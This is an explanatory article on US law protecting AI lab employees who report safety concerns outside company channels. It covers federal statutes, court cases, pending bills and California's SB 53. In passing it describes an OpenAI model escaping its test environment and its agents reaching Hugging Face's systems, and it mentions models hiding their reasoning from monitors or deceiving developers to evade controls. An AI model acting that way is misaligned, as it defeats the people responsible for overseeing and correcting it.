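# Legal protection for AI lab employees who raise safety concerns outside internal channels

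## What happens legally when an AI lab employee takes a safety concern outside the company?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers allege that this was a pretext and that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

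Whistleblowing is when someone inside an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger to a person who may be able to act on it. An employee of an AI developer who takes a safety concern outside the company's internal channels (a manager, a hotline, a safety committee, the board) risks being fired, being sued over confidential information and sometimes losing company shares. In the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, no single federal law determines when an employer may do these things, so the employee's protection depends on a mix of whistleblower statutes, labour law, contracts and state law.

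### At-will employment and retaliation

Employment in every US state except Montana is at will by default, meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and need not state the reason. A contract can override this rule. British and most continental European employers generally need a reason that a tribunal would accept, at least once the worker has served a qualifying period. An American engineer, by contrast, has no claim merely because her dismissal was unfair. She has to find a specific law that forbids the company's reason for dismissing her.

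Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer does to a worker because of an act the law protects. A company that openly dismisses someone for criticising it has therefore not retaliated, in the legal sense, unless some law protects the criticism.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation complaints under many of the federal statutes. Its manual for investigators defines an "adverse action" as anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from protected activity, including a pay cut, a transfer to worse work, a threat, or blacklisting with other employers. But according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, by the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of the House of Representatives on whistleblower law, private-sector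 whistleblowers remain exposed to civil suits such as defamation claims, and federal laws generally give no protection against a retaliatory investigation. A company can therefore investigate a worker for a long time before it does anything the worker can challenge.

Legal protection also depends on what the employee did. Whistleblower statutes mainly cover disclosures of information, such as giving a regulator test results it did not have that show a model evades its monitoring. They mostly do not cover opinions, even well-informed ones. An employee who tells a reporter that the industry is moving too fast is voicing an opinion, and may reveal nothing confidential. If an employee walks out with colleagues in protest, any protection comes from labour law, which covers concerted activity. This means action by workers together, or by one on behalf of others, that concerns their interests as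 employees.

A single public statement can both express an opinion and disclose information. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, resigned publicly in September 2026 and warned that some researchers in the field see a real possibility that the systems they build will kill everyone. His warning is mostly an opinion about the future, but it also reveals what colleagues believe, so a lawyer would want to review it sentence by sentence.

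The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech only against government restriction. Its text names Congress, and the courts have extended it to the states and to public bodies generally, but it does not bind private companies. A private AI developer therefore does not violate the amendment by dismissing an employee for opinions expressed in an interview or an essay, however serious the subject.

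The First Amendment does bind government employers, so a researcher at a government testing laboratory would have some protection. To qualify, public employees must usually speak in their private capacity, and the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that a court may rule against them unless the public's interest in learning about the wrongdoing outweighs the government's interest in restricting the information.

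### Who receives the concern

A worker can take a concern to a manager, the board, a regulator or state attorney general, a legislature, an outside evaluator, the press, or the general public. Legal protection is usually strongest for reports to public authorities, common but inconsistent for internal reports, and limited for disclosures to the press, so it does not decline steadily as recipients get further from the company's control.

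OSHA's general categories of protected activity include complaining to a supervisor or to someone with the power to take corrective action. This seems to include a board member, although some statutes protect only people who go to an authority.

An external report is one made to a public authority. The agency's manual lists safety, securities, aviation and nuclear regulators, police and fire departments, Congress and the President as possible recipients, but which of them counts depends on the statute. A nuclear plant worker can report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and has a statute that covers such reports, while no federal regulator has comparable authority over the AI industry. Members of Congress can receive reports and can also press a company directly, although a letter from them creates no legal right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin,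 2026) reports on one such letter, in which twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

Outside evaluators are the newest recipients of safety concerns and the hardest to classify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, is neither a manager nor a public authority. A lab largely decides what its staff may tell METR. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and said that its employees should share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, as the Hindustan Times report also says.

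An employee who stays within such permissions has committed no breach, but one who goes beyond them has given confidential information to a private third party, and none of the general categories in OSHA's manual plainly covers that disclosure. That could change if Congress followed the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, which recommend protecting disclosures to Congress, inspectors general "or another independent investigator". A dismissed employee cannot sue on those standards, however, because they are recommendations for drafting new laws.

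Public disclosure means giving information to the press or the general public. This is an established route for federal employees, and the American University Law Review article *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) lists the media among the common audiences for their reports. In the private sector, OSHA treats talking to the media about an unsafe or unhealthful workplace as possibly protected, based on a 1982 decision by a federal court in Kansas. It instructs its regional offices to consult government lawyers about social media posts. The 1982 decision concerns danger to people who work in the building, so it would be a weak basis for protecting an employee who warns that a model endangers the public.

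### The four conditions of protection

Protection usually depends on who receives the report, who the worker is, what she disclosed and what she reasonably believed. A report that meets every condition of the relevant law is a protected disclosure.

Legal protection can depend on a worker's employer and role, whatever the concern is. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil service employees, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), but not the staff of private companies. Private-sector protection varies by industry, and the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds observes that technology workers have no dedicated federal statute. They have to bring their case under a law written for another purpose, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the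 Enron accounting scandal. Some laws cover applicants, interns and volunteers and others do not, so two people who work on the same model and report the same problem can have different rights.

The content must then fall into a category that the statute names, such as fraud, gross mismanagement or a workplace hazard. The worker needs a reasonable belief in what she reports, meaning one that a person with her knowledge could reasonably hold, even if it proves wrong. For example, a researcher who reports that her company hid a failed safety test from investors generally keeps her protection if the model turns out to have passed, provided that the evidence she had pointed to a failure. A specialist's concern probably carries more weight than a novice's, but a court may also expect a specialist to have noticed an innocent explanation.

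### How a worker proves retaliation

OSHA investigates complaints under 25 statutes, all with the same four elements: the worker did something protected, the employer knew or suspected it, the worker suffered an adverse action, and the protected act caused that action.

Suppose an engineer reports a concealed safety failure to a federal agency under a statute that protects the report, and three weeks later the company dismisses her for copying files without permission. Her protected report and the harm she suffered are easy to show. Showing that the company knew about the report may be harder, especially if she made it anonymously. Under OSHA's rules, it is enough that the employer suspected her of reporting, and an investigator may infer knowledge from the circumstances, for instance because the report concerned a system that only she worked on. If the executive who dismissed her didn't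 know about the report but acted on the recommendation of a supervisor who did, and who wanted her gone because of it, the supervisor's knowledge and motive count as the executive's. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.

Most disputes are over whether the company dismissed the worker because of the report. Direct evidence, such as a dismissal letter that mentions the report, is rare, so workers usually rely on circumstantial evidence: a short gap between report and dismissal, hostile remarks, a company explanation that keeps changing, or milder treatment of colleagues who did what the worker was supposedly dismissed for but reported nothing. How strong a causal link the worker must show depends on the statute.

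| Standard | What the worker must show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | The employer would not have taken the action without the protected act | Occupational Safety and Health Act |
| Motivating factor | The protected act was a substantial factor | Six environmental statutes |
| Contributing factor | The protected act played some part, alone or with other factors | Sarbanes-Oxley Act and most newer statutes |

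The contributing-factor standard is the most favourable to workers. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a whistleblower who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that the protected activity contributed to the employer's decision, but need not prove "retaliatory intent", which the Court took to mean something like animus. How small a contribution is enough remains contested. OSHA's manual uses an older definition, which counts anything that "tends to affect in any way" the outcome. In 2025, the appeals court hearing *Murray* on remand held that a jury instruction in nearly those words set too low a standard.

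Once the worker has shown that the report was a contributing factor, the company escapes liability only if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. OSHA explains this standard as "highly probable or reasonably certain". In the engineer's case, the company would want records of other people it dismissed for copying files. Evidence that a colleague received only a warning for the same thing would be very damaging. Under the environmental statutes, the employer need only show that the same outcome was more likely than not.

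OSHA requires its investigators to test for pretext, which is a stated reason that hides the real one. They look at whether the misconduct happened, whether the company followed its own disciplinary procedure, and whether its behaviour towards the worker changed after the report. Proof of pretext helps any claim, but a worker under a contributing-factor statute can win without it. Even if the engineer did copy the files and the company acted partly for that reason, she still has a case if her report was also one of the reasons, unless the company can meet its burden of proof.

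The employee may also have very little time to file a retaliation claim. Deadlines range from 30 days, under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, to three years, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

### Danger without a broken law

These rules on proof matter only if the law protects the report. The central difficulty for AI employees is that most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegality, whereas many of the harms that AI safety researchers fear would break no law, or none until the damage had happened. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in June 2024 in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

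Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue for wider protection in an opinion piece, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They cite an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear, they write, whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. They note that private-sector statutes generally cover specific forms of wrongdoing and that most state laws cover only violations of law, with New York as an exception.

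Many current AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps for signs of bad behaviour. Some researchers fear that new designs will let models do more of this reasoning out of sight. Building such a model does not by itself break any law, so an employee who warns the government about it may have a serious safety concern but no violation to report. If the company had told its investors that the model's reasoning would stay readable, however, that might be a false statement, and the warning might fall under a fraud statute. The employee's protection would then depend on what the company had promised, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

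Some laws protect reports of danger as well as reports of illegal conduct. Safety statutes cover reports of some hazards, mostly those to workers or in particular industries such as nuclear power and rail. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law, but it protects only federal employees.

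There is a case for protecting only reports of illegal conduct. A court can measure such a report against a fixed rule, while a danger is a forecast, and AI researchers disagree widely in their forecasts. An employer might also reasonably worry that every dispute over a product launch would become a protected disclosure. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal employees have had the danger test for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before anyone may speak. This seems a good answer to the claim that courts cannot apply the test at all. It is less clear how they would interpret the word "specific" when nobody has yet seen the harm and the employee's evidence is a set of test results that her own colleagues read differently.

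## What does existing US federal whistleblower law protect?

Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private-sector workers, so a researcher who wants to warn about a dangerous model has to rely on a statute about investors, workplace hazards or government spending. Besides Sarbanes-Oxley, the main financial statute is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crash, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Each law protects a report only if it covers the employer, the subject and the recipient.

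| Law | Employers | Subjects | Recipients | Time to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Listed companies and their contractors | Fraud, breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, internal investigators | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank | Any employer | Breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Usually six years |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Most private employers | Workplace hazards | Mainly OSHA and the employer | 30 days |
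| 41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Federal contractors and grantees | Contract abuses, danger to the public | Congress, inspectors general, some officials and managers | Three years |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and fraud on investors

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies, mostly listed on a stock exchange, that have securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file regular reports with it. It also applies to the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. The section protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law on fraud against shareholders, but these categories do not include danger to the public.

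The employee can report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or inside the company to a supervisor or anyone with authority to investigate misconduct. Trevor Murray, the plaintiff in *Murray v. UBS*, reported only inside the bank. He told his supervisor that leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew research that was supposed to be independent, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards.

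A worker has 180 days to complain to OSHA. If the Labor Department does not reach a final decision within another 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She can win reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Her employer cannot hold her to an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. Reinstatement could be worth more to an AI researcher than back pay, because much of her compensation may be shares that vest only if she stays.

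In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that section 806 also covers employees of private contractors that serve public companies. The plaintiffs were two former employees of private firms that managed mutual funds for Fidelity. The funds were public companies but had no employees of their own, so a rule that protected only a public company's direct staff would have protected nobody in a position to see fraud there.

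OpenAI and Anthropic both supply models to listed companies, so *Lawson* gives their staff an argument for protection even when their employer is private, though the argument is probably narrow. The *Lawson* plaintiffs had reported alleged fraud affecting the funds' shareholders, the Court left the outer limits of its ruling open, and some lower courts have since refused to protect contractors' employees whose complaints did not involve fraud on a public company's investors. An OpenAI engineer might qualify if she reported that her company had given Microsoft false safety results and that Microsoft had repeated them to its shareholders. She would have a much weaker case if she reported only that the model was dangerous.

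### When a safety warning becomes a securities matter

Suppose a publicly traded developer states in its annual report that it releases models only after they pass certain safety tests, and an engineer learns that it released one that had failed them. The failure is a safety problem, but it also means the annual report contains a false statement that investors may have relied on. Section 806 can protect her for reporting that false statement.

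An engineer does not have to prove fraud to be protected. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, held in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009) that an employee's theory must at least approximate the basic elements of securities fraud. These include a false or misleading statement, a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, and knowledge or recklessness on the company's part. If the engineer describes only the hazard, the company can easily argue that she never reported fraud. She would do better to attach the company's statement to investors and explain how the test results contradict it.

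A company's silence about a danger is harder to use as the basis for a fraud report than a false statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that tells investors nothing about its safety tests may therefore run less risk of a fraud claim than one that describes them in detail and gets something wrong. Vague assurances are also a poor basis for a report, because courts often treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too general for an investor to rely on.

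The SEC brought and settled charges against two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A case about false safety claims would need a similar kind of evidence but would probably be harder to prove, because experts disagree more about whether a model is safe than about whether a firm uses one.

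### What a stock market listing changes

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States, so section 806 covers their US-based staff, including those at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. It probably does not cover DeepMind's researchers in London, because federal appeals courts have declined to apply it to employees who work abroad, most recently in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), which concerned a Morgan Stanley employee in Hong Kong.

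For a developer that started as a private company, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies once the company has a registered class of securities or a duty to file regular reports. Applying to list its shares is not enough, because an offering creates that duty only when the company's registration statement takes effect. Elsewhere in Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress defined an "issuer" to include a company whose registration is still pending, but it did not use that definition in section 806. An employee who reports a misleading draft prospectus to her manager a month before the listing may therefore have no direct claim under the section, even though a correction then would help investors most.

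An unlisted company can also come under the section, because it must generally register its shares once it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's test for experienced or wealthy investors. Staff who received their shares as pay usually do not count towards those shareholder totals, so having many employees with equity will not normally trigger registration.

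Once the company is listed, it has to publish annual and quarterly reports on its business and main risks. This gives employees many more statements to compare with what they see at work, but it doesn't give them a right to report danger as such.

### Going to a newspaper: Tides v. Boeing

Section 806 does not protect disclosures to the press. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2011 decision in *Tides v. Boeing*, which binds federal trial courts in the states where most large American AI developers are headquartered.

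Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann worked in a Boeing group that audited computer controls over the company's financial reporting. They believed managers were pressing auditors to rate those controls as effective, and both eventually spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. Boeing fired both men for breaking its rule against releasing company information to the media without clearance.

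The two auditors relied on the statute's wording, which protects an employee who causes information "to be provided" to an agency or to Congress. They argued that a press story might well do this, because officials read newspapers. The court rejected this reading because almost anyone might eventually pass information on to the government, so the list of permitted recipients would be pointless. It also noted that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" of certain kinds by federal employees, suggesting that Congress knew how to write a broader rule when it wanted one.

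The same reasoning seems to apply to disclosures to outside evaluators. An employee who sends METR concealed test results on her own initiative would be in much the same position as Tides and Neumann. She might have an argument for protection if the company had engaged METR to investigate the problem, because section 806 protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. No well-known decision applies those words to an AI evaluator.

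An employee who complained to her manager does not lose protection for that complaint by later talking to a reporter. She can still argue that the complaint contributed to her dismissal. But the interview gives the company a separate, lawful reason to dismiss her, and a strong one under *Tides*.

### Dodd-Frank and the order of reporting

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation by any employer, listed or not. This matters to staff at private AI developers because private companies also sell shares to investors, and federal law forbids them to lie when doing so. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with defrauding investors about what its technology could do.

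Dodd-Frank protects workers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, was fired after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not gone to the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's retaliation rule did not cover him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

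Under SEC rules adopted in 2020, Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she has already reported to the Commission in writing. If she writes to the SEC and then tells her manager, the Court's reasoning protects her even if the company punishes her for telling the manager and doesn't know about the letter. If she tells only her manager, and the company is private and has no relevant tie to a listed one, neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley is likely to help her. Many employees who think of themselves as loyal will tell their manager first.

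Dodd-Frank offers more to those who meet this condition. They can sue in federal court without going to OSHA first, and they can recover reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. They can also receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. SEC Rule 21F-17 separately forbids companies to obstruct communication with the agency. However, appeals courts have allowed employers to send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to private arbitration, which employers cannot do with section 806 claims.

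### Workplace safety law

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to most private employers, whether or not they are publicly traded. It protects employees who complain about unsafe conditions, take part in official proceedings or exercise other rights under the Act. The complaint must concern health or safety at work. A data-centre technician who reports exposed high-voltage equipment has a good claim to protection, and so does a biologist at an AI company who reports that its laboratory stores pathogens carelessly.

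The Occupational Safety and Health Act is unlikely to protect a researcher who warns that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Act requires employers to address recognised hazards in the workplace, but this danger is no greater for the lab's employees than for the rest of the public.

Appeals courts have held that a worker cannot sue under section 11(c) herself, even if the section covers her complaint. Only the Labor Department can bring the case. If the department sues and wins, a court can order reinstatement with back pay and other appropriate relief. If it declines to sue, her claim under this section ends.

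### Federal contractors and the danger test

Two statutes about government contracts come closest to what AI safety researchers want. 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees of most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 does the same for the Defense Department and NASA. According to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, the disclosures they protect include those about gross mismanagement of a federal contract, gross waste of federal funds, breaches of law related to a contract, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which the Whistleblower Protection Act also covers for federal employees.

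The danger may not have to come from the government work. Section 4712 requires mismanagement and breaches of law to be connected to a federal contract or grant, but its wording on danger includes no such requirement. On that reading, a researcher whose employer sells software to the Treasury could be protected for reporting a dangerous consumer product that the Treasury has never bought. A company would contest this, and it could cite Representative Eric Burlison, who presented a bill to amend both statutes in July 2026. In the Congressional Record (2026), he describes a danger "related to a contract or grant", although the bill's danger clause contains no such limit. One member's summary on the House floor is weak evidence of the meaning of a statute that Congress passed years earlier, so the employee probably has the better argument on the text.

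The permitted recipients are members of Congress and representatives of its committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement officials, courts and grand juries, and people at the company whose job is to investigate misconduct. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The worker generally has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, and after complaining she may be able to sue in federal court with a jury. She can recover her job, back pay and legal fees. These statutes also use the contributing-factor standard.

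In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It is less certain whether these awards make every researcher at those companies an "employee of a contractor." OpenAI's award went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and was an "other transaction" agreement, which federal law treats as distinct from ordinary contracts and grants. OpenAI could argue on both grounds that the Defense Department statute does not cover a researcher in its main business who is dismissed over a warning about ChatGPT. That argument would be harder to make if the same company had signed an ordinary procurement contract with a civilian agency. An employee who plans to rely on these laws would need to know which company employs her, what agreements it holds and whether they are still in force.

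The False Claims Act may also apply if a contractor lies to the government about safety. It punishes those who obtain federal money through false claims, forbids retaliation against employees who try to stop such claims, and allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. A developer would be an obvious target if it charged an agency for a model and falsely certified that the model had passed the required tests, but not if it had honestly reported an alarming result.

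The contractor statutes largely exclude work for the intelligence agencies. They do not apply to the agencies themselves, or to a disclosure by a contractor's employee if it relates to an agency's activities or if she discovered the information while working for an agency. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects some reports that intelligence contractors' employees make through official channels, but leaves enforcement to the President. Some of the most serious cases could therefore fall outside the contractor statutes, such as a researcher who discovers during intelligence work that a model helps users plan cyberattacks.

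Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, also complicates reports to Congress. It requires contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch and to follow instructions to withhold privileged material. An executive order cannot override a statute, and this one does not mention employees. But the contractor statutes exempt reprisals that a federal official orders through a mandatory directive within his authority. National Law Review notes that no court has decided whether an instruction under the order could qualify.

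### The contractor bill of 2026

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would close that exception. The Senate passed it as S. 4631 on 21 May 2026. Under the Senate-passed text (congress.wiki, 2026), no executive branch official would have authority to request a reprisal, and the head of the agency could propose discipline for any official who did. The bill would also protect former employees for what they disclosed before they left, and contractors themselves as well as their staff. Companies could no longer use arbitration agreements to keep these claims out of court.

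The bill would protect workers who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. This would not protect an engineer who refuses to release a model because she thinks it is dangerous, unless the release would also break such a rule. The bill would not add reporters or outside evaluators to the permitted recipients of disclosures. It would also keep the danger test and the required connection to federal contracts or grants. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in November 2026, would cover AI companies with or without that connection.

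The House and Senate texts are nearly identical except in their treatment of contractors for the intelligence agencies. The Senate's text would delete the exclusion and bring these contractors under both statutes. The House passed its version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July, and FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that it does not cover them. That is a large omission for AI developers that work with the intelligence agencies.

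The House debated the Senate's bill on 30 November and approved it by voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman objected that too few members were present, which postponed the final vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The House passed an amended version on 2 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026). The bill then went back to the Senate, which must agree to the changes or settle them with the House before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse. If the amendment follows the House's July text, the intelligence exclusion will remain.

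## What do California, New York and Illinois add?

California, New York and Illinois all protect some private-sector employees who report a danger to the public, even if the employer hasn't broken any law. Only California has a rule specifically for AI companies, and it covers fewer people and fewer dangers than the general laws of the other two states. None of the three states protects an employee for going to a newspaper. Which law applies usually depends on where the employee works, so a researcher in San Francisco probably can't rely on New York law just because her company has an office in Manhattan.

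### Who counts as a whistleblower under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly sets transparency duties for AI developers. Its whistleblower rules, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training of the same model. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly meet both thresholds.

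SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
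- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This test depends on an employee's duties, not her rank. A junior member of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, as should a security engineer who guards the weights, but a recruiter or salesperson would not. Coverage is less clear for someone like an engineer who trains models and discovers a safety problem by accident. She could argue that she was "addressing" the risk when she raised it, but her employer would reply that she was never responsible for doing so. The law is too new for the courts to have settled this.

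Legislators removed contractors from the bill shortly before it passed. Third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) therefore have no protection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The definition does not mention former employees either. A researcher fired for a report she made while employed can still sue, but the section probably does not protect her if she resigns before writing to the attorney general.

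### What "catastrophic risk" means

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has breached the transparency duties in SB 53.

The definition of catastrophic risk has several elements, and a danger must satisfy all of them. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model, which includes models that the company uses only internally. The model must be likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does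 one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to, the deaths would not be one incident, and the chatbot's conduct might not fit any of the three categories. An attack on a hospital by a criminal using a model also seems to fall outside the second category, because a human is directing it.

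Even a risk that meets the definition may not be enough, because the employee must also believe that it endangers public health or safety. A model that could autonomously steal $2 billion from banks would pose a catastrophic risk under the definition, but the company could argue that purely financial loss doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety.

SB 53 also has exceptions for risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and "lawful activity of the federal government". An engineer who warns that a military agency's lawful use of a model could kill civilians may therefore have no protection under the danger provision. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, or where federal law pre-empts it.

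The law protects covered employees who report a danger even if it is only a foreseeable risk. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the statute does not support that reading. Most of the critical safety incidents it defines do involve actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not which dangers they can report.

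The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how hard the numerical threshold could be to meet. The agents acted without human direction and outside OpenAI's control, so their conduct fits both the second and third categories. But an employee who had warned of the attack beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She might have argued that agents able to break into one technology company could just as easily attack a power grid. A judge would then have to decide whether that danger was specific or only hypothetical.

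### Reporting a breach of the transparency rules

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this catastrophic threshold. They leave out the second kind of protected report from their comparison, though it will probably be more useful.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also may not make materially false or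 misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

These duties turn some broken promises into violations of law. Suppose a large developer's framework says that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before using it extensively inside the company, and an employee on the testing team learns that managers skipped the test. She can report the breach with the published framework and evidence that managers skipped it, without estimating how many people might die. Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty against the company, of up to $1 million per violation.

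A company can make such reports harder by promising less. If its framework promises only "appropriate" testing, an employee will struggle to show that a particular decision violated it.

### Recipients and contracts

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR. The act probably covers a report to the FBI, but it does not define "federal authority", so a company could dispute whether an individual member of Congress is one.

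The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 requires that office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. A covered employee who used it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Writing to the attorney general, or sending the same report to both offices, would be safer.

Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, so the public may never learn what a particular employee reported. The attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 2027, the attorney general must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures the office has reviewed.

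Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. This overrides a confidentiality agreement only for disclosures to the listed recipients about the listed subjects. San Francisco Public Press notes that the act has no express rule on cancelling an employee's shares. An agreement that cancelled a covered employee's shares because she wrote to the attorney general would probably still violate the act, either as a contract that prevents disclosure or as retaliation. The act would not prohibit an agreement that cancelled her shares for criticising the company in an interview.

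### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

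An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach. Protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter standard. An employee with an honest suspicion and little evidence can therefore use the channel, but she might lose a retaliation case if the company identifies and dismisses her.

### Proof and remedies

SB 53 uses essentially the same contributing-factor standard as Sarbanes-Oxley, with the same burden of proof on the employer.

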